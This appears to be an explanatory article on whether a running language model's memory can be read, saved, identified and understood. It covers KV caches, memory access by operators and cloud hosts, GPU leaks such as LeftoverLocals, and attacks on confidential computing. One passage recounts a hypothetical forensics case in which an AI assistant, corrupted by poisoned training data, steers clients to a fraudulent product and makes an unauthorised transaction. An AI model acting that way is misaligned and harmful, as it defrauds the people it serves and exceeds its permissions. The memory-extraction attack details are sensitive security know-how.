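# Can the memory of a running AI system be decoded, and would that explain the system?

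## What does the memory of a running AI system hold?

A running AI system is a computer program, so it keeps everything it is working on in memory as numbers. In a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, those numbers include everything the model learned in training, an encoded version of the conversation so far, and the intermediate results of calculating the next word. Whoever runs the machine can in principle copy all these numbers, a level of access that neuroscientists have never had to a brain.

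People might hope to decode a copy of a running AI system's memory and find out why the system does what it does. Several fields work on parts of this problem. Memory forensics recovers evidence from copies of a computer's memory. Reverse engineering works out how software functions without its design documents or source code. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do the same for the computations inside a trained neural network. People in these fields use the word "decode" for different achievements, and a success in one can easily be mistaken for a success in another. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about what the numbers in memory are and where they are stored.

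### Bytes, addresses and pointers

Computer memory is a long row of bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, so it has 256 possible values, which programmers usually write as two hexadecimal (base-16) digits, from 00 to FF. Every byte has an address, which is its number in the row. A program that looks up an address gets back a value with no label. The code that uses the value determines whether it is part of a photograph, a bank balance or an instruction to the processor.

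Take four neighbouring bytes: 00 00 80 3F. Most current processors put the least significant byte first, so as a 32-bit integer these make hexadecimal 3F800000, which is 1,065,353,216. Other code might treat the same bytes as a 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format for fractions. That format splits the 32 bits into a sign bit s, an eight-bit exponent e and a 23-bit fraction f, and the value is

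(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f / 2^23)

Here s is 0, e is 127 and f is 0, so the value is exactly 1.0. The bytes might also be two 16-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a format common in AI that keeps only the upper half of the 32-bit one, they are 0.0 and 1.0. In the older 16-bit format, which gives fewer bits to the exponent, the second number is 1.875. On a machine that puts the most significant byte first, the original integer would be 32,831.

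All of these are correct arithmetic, and nothing in the four bytes favours one over another. Context can rule some out. Language models represent text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own integer. Meta's Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so 32,831 could be a token and 1,065,353,216 could not. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues use this check, among others, to search a phone's memory for deleted chats. They treat a run of integers as a candidate only if every one of them falls inside the vocabulary.

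Programs avoid such guesswork because programmers agreed beforehand on the arrangement, which is called a data structure. A simple data structure for a list might use four bytes for the number of items, then eight bytes for the address where the items begin, with each item stored as a four-byte integer. The address is a pointer, a stored number that gives the location of another piece of data. Real programs contain enormous numbers of pointers, many leading to structures that hold further pointers.

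The phone apps that Xu and colleagues examined all run on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary hardware. For each session, it keeps a central structure with a pointer to a store of intermediate results. Another structure points to the token numbers, with a position and a sequence label for each. Anyone who has the pointers and knows the layout can find the conversation directly. Without the pointers, the values may well still be in memory, but nothing marks where they start or what they are.

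Investigators use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between raw bytes and the objects those bytes represent. To close it, they must know the data structures, which they can learn from source code, documentation or long trial and error.

### How a language model produces a word

The smallest Llama 3.2 model is a convenient example because it fits on a phone and its dimensions are easy to multiply. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card lists 1.23 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted and that normally stay fixed while the model runs.

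Suppose the latest token in a conversation is number 32,831. The program copies the 2,048 numbers in row 32,831 of a large table, called the embedding table. This list of numbers, called a vector, stands for the token. It passes through 16 layers in order, and each layer changes it in two steps.

The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer multiplies the vector by three different matrices of weights to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token so far, including the current one, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

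share of token j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here q·k_j is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and d is the length of the vectors, 64 in this model. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its token's share. If the key of a token forty places back matches the query well, that token's value dominates the sum.

Each layer runs this procedure many times in parallel with different weights, and each parallel copy is called a "head". Llama 3.2 1B has 32 query heads in each layer. To save memory, every four query heads share one set of keys and values, so there are only 8 key-value (KV) heads.

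In the second step, the layer expands the vector from 2,048 numbers to 8,192, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 2,048. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so the vector that leaves layer 16 is a running total of contributions from every layer.

The program then compares this final vector with every row of the embedding table. This gives 128,256 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The same exponential formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds its number to the list and starts again with the new token. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure whose output depends only on a stored internal state, so the same state and the same probabilities produce the same draw.

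The temporary numbers the program computes, from the first vector to the logits, are called activations. Most are useless once the next layer has its input, but the program needs the keys and values again for every later token. They never change, because a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The program saves them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to run the whole conversation through all 16 layers again for each new token.

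### How much there is, and where it lies

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's dimensions:

values per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension

The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. For Llama 3.2 1B, this gives 2 × 16 × 8 × 64 = 16,384 numbers for every token. A conversation of 256 tokens, perhaps 200 English words, requires storing 4,194,304 numbers.

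Measurements of real memory match the formula. In Llama 3.2 sessions with room for 256 tokens, Xu and colleagues counted 4.194 million cached values, the number the formula gives for the 1B model. At two bytes per value, that comes to 8.4 megabytes, close to the 8.66 they measured. For the same number of tokens, they found 3.670 million values in a Qwen 2.5 model and 13.631 million in a Gemma 2 model, because the models have different dimensions. Someone who finds an unlabelled block of memory can therefore work backwards from its size to narrow down which model produced it.

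Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.24 billion weights, including 263 million in the embedding table and 61 million in each layer. At two bytes each, they take up 2.5 gigabytes. The cache for a short chat is tiny by comparison, but it grows with every token. Somewhere past 75,000 tokens, which is within the model's limit of 131,072, the cache holds more numbers than there are weights.

On a phone, all of this may be in one program's memory. Large systems run on servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and have their own memory. Such a server usually divides the data as follows.

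| Item | When it changes | Usual location on a GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed while the model runs | GPU memory |
| KV cache | Grows with every token | GPU memory, sometimes with overflow in main memory |
| Other activations | New values overwrite them almost at once | GPU memory |
| Token buffer (the list of token numbers) | Gains one integer per token | Main memory, with working copies on the GPU |
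| Random-number state | Changes with every draw | Either, depending on the software |
| Pointers and most other data structures | Constantly | Main memory |

A running AI system's data is split between GPU memory and main memory, which makes a copy of either one hard to interpret. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and presents a tool that recovers neural networks from copies of memory. GPU memory has its own address space, which the main processor cannot reach directly. The weights are stored there as arrays, one after another with no visible boundaries, and only data structures in main memory show where each array starts and ends. Making sense of the weights therefore requires copies of both memories, since main memory holds few of the weights itself.

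A copy of memory from a single moment contains the weights and the whole KV cache, but only a small fraction of the other activations, because the program has already reused the space that held the rest. To study the activations behind a word the model produced ten minutes earlier, a researcher needs to have recorded them at the time or to run the same tokens through the same weights again.

The largest systems are far bigger than anything on a phone. On 5 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model for anyone to download and run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the world's largest open model by number of parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters,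 more than two thousand times as many as Llama 3.2 1B has. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, the same as those of the previous version, K3, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). At two bytes per weight they would be more than three times as large, but K3's format uses only about four bits per weight, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs.

K3 also shows that a model may need to hold much more in memory than it uses at any moment. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that the second step of a layer has 896 smaller blocks, called experts, instead of one large block. K3 sends each token through only 16 of them, so it uses about 104 billion parameters to process a token. All 2.8 trillion must still be in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

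No single GPU can hold that much. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes two machines with sixteen GPUs in total, where each GPU holds 102.75 gigabytes of weights. The memory of such a system consists of sixteen GPU memories and two main memories, all changing at once.

The simple cache formula used for Llama doesn't work for this model either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, of which only 24 use a form of attention that stores something for every token, and they store it in compressed form. The other 69 keep a running state of fixed size. This is another example of the semantic gap, because an investigator has to learn how this particular software lays out its memory. The cache can still grow very large when a server handles many long conversations. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide for operators, includes a configuration that sets aside 2,399 gigabytes of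 main memory for cached values that no longer fit on the GPUs, which is one and a half times the size of the weights.

### Reading, saving, identifying and understanding

"Decoding the memory" of a system like this can mean at least four different things.

*Reading* memory means copying its bytes into a memory image, a file with the raw contents of a computer's or program's memory at a certain time. This requires access to the machine and enough disk space, but it does not require knowing what the bytes are for.

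*Saving* is capturing a state from which the system can start again. A saved state that is complete and consistent enough for this is a snapshot. A copy can be inconsistent because a running program changes its memory during copying. If the copy has a pointer from one instant and the data it leads to from a later one, an investigator may still learn a lot from it, but a program that resumes from it may crash. Small omissions also matter. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt a chat session from a phone, they restored the state of the random-number generator and the latest logits along with the cache. Without the old generator state, the session would still run but might continue with different words.

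*Identifying* the data, or closing the semantic gap, means saying what each stored item is, for example, that these 64 numbers are the key that layer 9 computed in its third KV head for the 113th token. This can succeed where saving fails. An investigator who finds only the token list can read the whole conversation but can't resume it. Saving can also succeed without identifying, since an operator can freeze and restart an entire machine without knowing what any byte in it stands for.

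*Understanding* is knowing why the system behaves as it does. The published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro show how different this is from the other three. Anyone with enough disk space can copy the weights, and anyone with enough GPUs can run the model and save its state at any time. The weight files list the name and shape of each array, so much of the identification is already done. None of this explains why the model answers one question well and the next badly.

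Identifying the data in ordinary software often makes the software much easier to understand, because a person decided what each field was for. If a field holds an account balance, its name or the code that uses it will usually show that. The programmers of a neural network decide only the shape of each array, and training determines the values. An investigator can therefore be certain that 64 numbers are a key from layer 9 and still have no idea what in the text makes that key match a query. Networks also tend to represent several properties with the same numbers, which is called superposition, so a number may not have a single meaning.

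Arguments about whether anyone understands these systems often depend on what "understanding" means, which is rarely precise. A workable definition is that to understand a system is to have an account of it that is much shorter than the full record and predicts both how the system will behave in conditions nobody has tried yet and what would happen if someone changed one of its parts.

Each condition excludes something that might otherwise pass as an explanation. An explanation must be shorter than the model because a complete copy predicts the model's behaviour very well, yet people can download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro without understanding it. It must hold in new cases because a list of past answers, or a plausible story fitted to them afterwards, may work only on cases already seen. It must also predict what happens when someone changes an activation, because a correlation can hold in new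 cases without being causal. For example, an activation that is high whenever the text is in French might make the model reply in French, or it might be a by-product with no effect on the reply. A researcher can test which is true by overwriting the activation and running the model again.

By this definition, understanding comes in degrees and applies to particular behaviours. A researcher could explain well how a model copies a name from earlier in a text, but not at all why it refuses a request. Perhaps some of what a model with trillions of weights does has no short account, and the most compact accurate description is about as large as the weights themselves. Researchers might then succeed completely at reading, saving and identifying, yet still be unable to understand the model in this sense.

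## Who can read that memory while the system runs?

The operator, host and users of a running AI system have very different access to its memory. Suppose a hospital rents a server from a cloud company, runs a language model on it and lets patients ask it questions. The hospital operates the model, so its software can copy out any weight or activation. The cloud company owns the machine and, unless the hospital has taken special precautions, can read the same data without the hospital's help. The patients see only their questions, the model's answers and how long each answer took.

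### Routes to the data

The operator has the simplest route. The program that runs the model has to keep track of every array to do its calculations. If a researcher at the hospital wants the output of layer 9, a few lines of code can copy that array from GPU memory to main memory before the program reuses the space. The copy already has a name and a shape, so there is no semantic gap. Interpretability researchers usually get their data this way.

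The machine's owner has to read a program's memory from outside the program. An operating system normally stops programs from reading one another's memory, but it can read all of that memory itself, and so can an administrator who controls it. Cloud servers usually also have a hypervisor, a lower layer of software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of all of them.

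Hardware can bypass much of this software. Disks, network cards and GPUs use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without involving the processor. This saves time, but a device that can reach every address can also copy the entire contents of memory.

An ordinary copy of main memory leaves out GPU memory, but administrators can freely read and change GPU memory unless a protected mode is on. They do this through ranges of addresses that the GPU makes available to the computer it is attached to, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Many servers also contain a small second computer for remote maintenance, with its own network connection. A technician who logs in to it can get full access to the server, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025).

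Other customers of the same cloud company may also be able to read the memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers attackers who control a neighbouring machine, control a GPU on the same high-speed links, or have physical access to the hardware. Each would get raw bytes without any record of where the arrays begin. Jain and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because common software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which reveals the layer boundaries and array shapes. Oygenblik and colleagues were less optimistic about raw GPU memory and relied on data structures in main memory to find the arrays. *CloakLM* proposes a defence that scatters the weights, so Jain and colleagues have some reason to stress the danger, but they also cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network exactly from recorded traffic between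 the processor and the GPU.

### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *LeftoverLocals* that on some GPUs, one user's program could read another user's chat without administrator rights. The leak came from local memory, a small, fast working area inside each of a GPU's compute units. GPUs run many short programs one after another, and the affected GPUs did not clear local memory in between, so the next program could read whatever the last one had left there.

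An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, which comes to about 5.5 megabytes per GPU call. The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters and roughly 33 layers, and the leak added up to about 181 megabytes over one query.

The leak contained far too little data to steal the model, but enough to reconstruct the reply. About 80 megabytes of it were weights, which the researchers judged enough to identify a publicly downloadable model. They then needed only the final vector, which the program compares with every token in the vocabulary. The vector was about 4 kilobytes, so it fitted entirely in local memory. Multiplying it by the downloaded weights gave the next token. The recovered text had some missing and duplicate words, and occasionally a related word in place of the right one, but it was easy to follow.

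The attack worked only if the spying program ran on the same machine at the same time as the model. To keep the attack simple, Trail of Bits replaced one of llama.cpp's multiplication routines with a more typical one, though its researchers thought a more complicated version would work without the change. Cloud companies rarely let customers share a GPU, so many cloud systems were probably safe, but Trail of Bits could not confirm this.

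The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google found it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the Intel hardware they tested showed no leak. By publication, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked. Qualcomm had corrected the firmware of some devices and Imagination had released a fix, while AMD was still looking into what it could do.

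### Splitting and encrypting the data

Large models are harder to copy because they are spread over many chips. In the sixteen-GPU deployment of Kimi K3, someone who can read one GPU's memory gets only about a sixteenth of the weights, roughly 100 gigabytes. Copying also takes time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured transfers of about 10 gigabytes per second between the main processor and a GPU in protected mode. At that speed, copying one GPU's share would take about ten seconds. The KV cache would change many times in that period, so a copy of it could mix data from different moments.

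Confidential computing is a stronger barrier, which uses hardware to keep even the machine's owner from reading a customer's data. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's main memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. This isn't enough for a language model, because the weights, activations and KV cache are exposed again once the work moves to an unprotected GPU, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200.

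A GPU needs its data in readable form to calculate with it. In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks outside access to a protected region of GPU memory, and the GPU encrypts whatever it sends to the main processor. The mode also disables a debugging port and limits the maintenance computer to basic information about the GPU's health. Before sending secrets, the customer can ask for an attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software running on it.

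Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100. They wrote a program that acted as a hostile administrator and tried to read all 16 megabytes of the GPU's control area, four bytes at a time. Without confidential mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it, only 0.02% did, at 1,042 locations. NVIDIA has not documented what most of those locations are for.

When a model is split across GPUs, the links between them also need protection. Hopper GPUs send each other unencrypted data. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for groups of up to eight GPUs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, which is too few for the sixteen-GPU deployment of Kimi K3. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, VentureBeat reports.

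Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the contents of GPU memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the B100 introduced this encryption. Asad and Grunseid describe the B200 similarly, but they studied its speed and assumed it was secure. Jain and colleagues write that in both generations the memory holds unencrypted data protected by access controls. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) give this account some support, because they mention encrypted traffic to external memory chips for one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, but not for the B200. Whether the memory is encrypted matters mainly if someone can get past the firmware or probe inside the chip package, and Gu and colleagues think that probing would very likely ruin the chip.

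Most operators don't use any of this protection. Jain and colleagues attribute this to delays of roughly 10 to 20%, but more recent measurements show that the slowdown can be smaller. On B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that throughput fell by 1 to 3% on a well-configured system and 30 to 40% on badly configured ones. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the loss on the newer B300 ranged from 1 to 7.5%. NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so neither source is neutral, but both compared the same hardware with the protection on and off.

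Confidential computing reduces the number of people who can read the memory, but the operator still can. The hospital's software runs inside the protected virtual machine and can copy out any activation. Some diagnostic tools stop working because their measurements could leak information, but the program can still read the data it uses.

### How well the protection holds

Researchers have found several ways around these protections since 2025. Gu and colleagues found two small leaks, neither of which reveals a conversation. The H100 encrypts the content of commands but leaves much of the information about them readable, and the time a transfer takes can reveal its size.

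Attacks on the main processor's memory are more serious. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory modules and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always look the same when encrypted. The researchers used these repetitions to recover a secret key that Intel processors use for attestation. With it, they could run AI software without protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check. The machine's owner could therefore read all of a customer's data even after the customer had received proof that the data were safe.

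De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used a small circuit board to drop some writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations.

Both attacks need someone to install hardware in the server. Intel (2025) says its technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks like the one in *TEE.fail*, and AMD takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. Confidential computing is supposed to let customers use a machine without trusting its owner, but the owner decides who can open the server. It therefore protects well against a curious administrator or another customer,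 but much less well against a dishonest cloud company.

Some attacks can be carried out entirely in software. Rowhammer attacks access rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports on one that got past a workstation GPU's error correction and gained full control of the computer. Anyone with that control can get to the data in every way an administrator can. The RTX A6000 uses a different type of memory from the H100 and B200, so the result may not carry over to them.

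### What investigators can reach and conclude

Investigators face the same differences in access after an AI system causes harm. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose organising these investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access means having the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. Grey-box access means having material around the model, such as logs, prompts and the documents it retrieved, but not the weights. Black-box access means having only inputs, outputs and timing.

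Access to memory doesn't fit neatly into these levels. A full copy of a server's memory includes the weights but not the training data, so it falls short of white-box access. So does downloading the published weights of Kimi K3. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that real cases are often mixed and treat the levels as shorthand.

They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, adapting a long-standing computer forensics rule that investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first. An "agent" in their list is an AI system that takes actions through other software.

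| Order | Evidence | When investigators can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU or other accelerator memory, including activations and the KV cache | Usually only if someone set up recording beforehand |
| 2 | The complete text given to the model | If the software logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and an agent's requests to other software, in transit | If a capture was running |
| 4 | Main memory of the software that runs the model | In principle with ordinary memory forensics, though tools for AI software are immature |
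| 5 | Logs of requests and replies | If logging was on |
| 6 | Collections of documents the model searches | As a copy from one moment, since the contents change |
| 7 | Saved records of an agent's actions, and its stored notes | If the agent's software keeps them |
| 8 | Weights | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the model | Usually only from the developer |

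The evidence at the top of the list is often gone before anyone knows there was an incident. The evidence at the bottom lasts and is often the most useful for finding the cause, but the developer has it and the people who were harmed do not. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion". If the second and eighth items survive, an investigator can recompute the activations, at least approximately, so losing the first item is less damaging than it sounds.

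The paper uses a hypothetical case to show what each level of access can establish. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer, which has white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, a finding the paper rates as high confidence. The firm, which has grey-box access, compares its logs, prompts and stored documents. It finds that a suspicious document does not cause the behaviour by itself and that the safety checks ran as configured. The paper rates these findings as medium confidence.

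A regulator with black-box access can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but can't tell whether the cause was in the model or in what the model was given to read. That finding is weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the developer has since updated the model, because there is no standard way to prove which version produced a particular answer.

These ratings are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's judgements about an imaginary case, and nobody has yet tested the scheme on a collection of real investigations. The high rating for white-box work is the most doubtful. They warn that the methods for tracing behaviour to training data or activations are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, and that the results indicate a cause but don't prove it. An investigator with access to every number in the system could therefore still name the wrong cause.

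## What does a saved copy of the complete state make possible?

An operator with a complete and consistent copy of a running AI system's state can stop the system and restart it later from the same point, or start it many times with small changes to see what happens. But most saved files hold only part of the state, and even a complete copy may contain parts that don't match each other.

### Four kinds of saved state

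A model checkpoint is a saved set of weights, such as the one Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Resuming training also requires the optimizer state, which consists of running averages for each weight, and the program's position in the training data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained so that outsiders could check every step. Its saved position in the data includes the number of documents already taken from each source, the state of the random-number generator that picks the next source, and any text left over from the last batch.

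A saved session records one conversation. It contains the token numbers, often with the KV cache and the generator state, and is useless without the weights. A process snapshot covers one running program, and a whole-machine snapshot covers the operating system and every program on it.

| Saved state | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Weights; for resuming training, also optimizer state and the position in the data | Conversations and the running program |
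| Saved session | Token numbers, often the KV cache, sampling settings and generator state | Weights, software, files and tools |
| Process snapshot | One program's memory, the point each of its threads has reached and its list of open files; GPU memory if the tool supports it | Contents of most files, other programs and other machines |
| Whole-machine snapshot | Memory of the operating system and all programs, usually with the disk | Other machines and online services; GPU memory unless the tool supports it |

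### Copies of a moment that never existed

Investigators often have to copy memory while the machine keeps running. Their software usually starts at the lowest address and works upwards in pages of 4 kilobytes. By the time it copies the last page, its copy of the first may be several minutes old.

Suppose a chat program stores the length of a conversation at a low memory address and the token list at a high one. The imaging software copies a length of 500. The model keeps generating text, and minutes later the software copies a list of 620 tokens. The memory image combines a length and a list that never existed together, and an investigator who trusts the length will miss 120 tokens. If the program has also moved the list and reused its old space in the meantime, a pointer copied before the move leads to unrelated data.

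Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, measured how often such mismatches occur. They recorded virtual machines with 4 gigabytes of memory, replayed the recordings and tracked what the kernel, the core of the operating system, wrote during a simulated copy. Even on idle machines, 14.6% of kernel pointers on Linux and 26.7% on Windows 10 led to a page that had changed before the software copied it. These are upper bounds, because the method counts any number that looks like a pointer. A Windows pointer was on average about 1.7 gigabytes from its target, so the software copied the pointer and its target minutes apart.

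The researchers then copied the memory of a Linux desktop ten times with ordinary office programs open. Each copy took about nine minutes on average, and all ten contained errors. The number of inconsistent kernel data structures per copy ranged from under 2,000 to over 20,000. Of the structures that describe running programs, 23% were inconsistent. In one copy, memory from the program that manages the graphical desktop appeared to belong to LibreOffice and Thunderbird, which an investigator could mistake for a sign of tampering.

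A pointer may lead to the right kind of data from a few minutes later, which an investigator is much less likely to notice than a pointer to the wrong kind of data, because the result looks plausible. *As if Time Had Stopped* (2023) proposes using indicators in the copied data to test whether a live copy is as consistent as an instantaneous one.

AI servers have far more memory than these test machines, and Oliveri and Balzarotti expect larger memories to make the problem worse because related data can be further apart. *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (2025) cites earlier work that found mismatched address tables were common on machines with more than 8 gigabytes or under heavy load. In a language model, the problem is mainly a risk to the KV cache and the pointers to it, not the weights.

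The reliable remedy is to stop the machine while copying it. A hypervisor can do this to a virtual machine, and other tools can do it to a single program.

### Freezing a program that uses GPUs

CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace, is an open-source tool that saves and restores running Linux programs. By itself it can't save what a program has stored on a GPU. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, combined it with NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint, which can. CUDA is the NVIDIA software through which programs use the GPU. The procedure has four steps:

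1. cuda-checkpoint blocks new GPU commands from the program and waits for current ones to finish.
2. CRIU stops the program's threads on the main processor.
3. cuda-checkpoint copies the GPU data into main memory and releases the GPU.
4. CRIU writes the program's memory, now including the GPU data, to disk.

To restore the program, the tools load its memory, put the GPU data back at the original addresses and let the threads continue. The addresses must be the same because the program's pointers still refer to them.

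Stoyanov and colleagues saved a snapshot of a training run of Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 GPU. The snapshot was 56 gigabytes, 97% of it from the GPU. At two bytes each, the weights would take up only 16 gigabytes, and much of the rest is data needed only for training. Saving took 77 seconds, including 47 to write the data to a hard disk, and restoring took 39 seconds. On a server with an older A100 GPU, saving took 146 seconds and restoring took 99.

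A snapshot of this kind works only on matching hardware, so one from a machine with four A100s needs another machine with four A100s. For models split across GPUs, the tools also could not save some of the connections between the chips. *Foundry* (April 2026) still described NVIDIA's feature as unsuitable for direct use on such models.

By September, a team at NVIDIA had worked around this with software that records the connections, removes them before saving and rebuilds them at the same addresses afterwards (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026, *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*). Using the serving program vLLM on eight GPUs, the team restored a server for the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B in 41 seconds, compared with 106 for an ordinary restart. The largest model they tried, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took 190 seconds to restore and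 only 157 to restart, because cuda-checkpoint copied GPU memory too slowly. A different design, which left the weights on the GPUs and kept a second copy of the program ready, recovered in about five seconds.

None of these snapshots contains a conversation, because the team takes them before the first user request. The team also leaves out the KV cache, which is empty at that point. If a server fails, the software reruns the interrupted requests, which typically takes seconds. The team says preserving conversations is possible but would require changes to the serving software.

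### Recomputing instead of saving

Recomputing a conversation's state requires little saved data besides the model's weights, because the tokens and weights determine the rest. In Llama 3.2 1B, the KV cache uses 32,768 bytes per token, while a token's ID fits in four bytes. The token list is therefore 8,192 times smaller than the cache it can replace.

To use this shortcut, an operator must keep the exact weights and token numbers, the software version, the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator. The text on the user's screen isn't enough, because the software usually adds hidden instructions and special markers, and the same text can sometimes correspond to different token sequences.

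How closely a rerun must match the original depends on its purpose. To recover the activations behind an old answer, a researcher also feeds in the tokens the model wrote, so small numerical differences can't change the text. The sampling state matters when the researcher wants to continue the conversation or check that the model would have generated the same tokens.

Ordinary programs can benefit from the same approach. *LooseLeaf* (2026) is about notebooks, in which programmers run code one piece at a time. Restoring a whole session with CRIU and cuda-checkpoint would take an estimated 4.4 seconds at the median, while loading only what the next piece of code needs takes 0.7 seconds.

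### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Even with all four items, a rerun may not match the original, because computers round the result of almost every addition of fractions, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Between 1 and 2, the values that the bfloat16 number format can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If a program adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds back to 1 again.

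A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. GPUs split these sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on the batch size, the number of requests they process together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed how large the effect can be. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They got 80 different answers, even though they had removed the random draw by setting the model to always choose the most probable token. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

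The team then replaced the GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new routines.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the order of addition depends on how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation misses the main cause, since the same multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results 1,000 times in a row. The lab attributes the differences to changes in batch size.

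Yuan and colleagues' measurements are valid under either explanation. They ran models in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, again always choosing the most probable token. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, the standard deviation across the combinations was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for the length of answers to the same question. With 32-bit numbers, both variations disappeared on this test. In one pair of runs, the model's two leading candidates for the next word were "know" and "have". "Know" led by six percentage points in one run, and "have" led by 0.01 in the other, so the runs chose different words, and everything after a different word can differ too.

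Deterministic software is now easier to get. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to the serving program SGLang. Results can still differ between machines after the batch problem is fixed, because splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this problem. In mixture-of-experts models, other requests can also affect which experts process a token, according to *DiFR* (2025).

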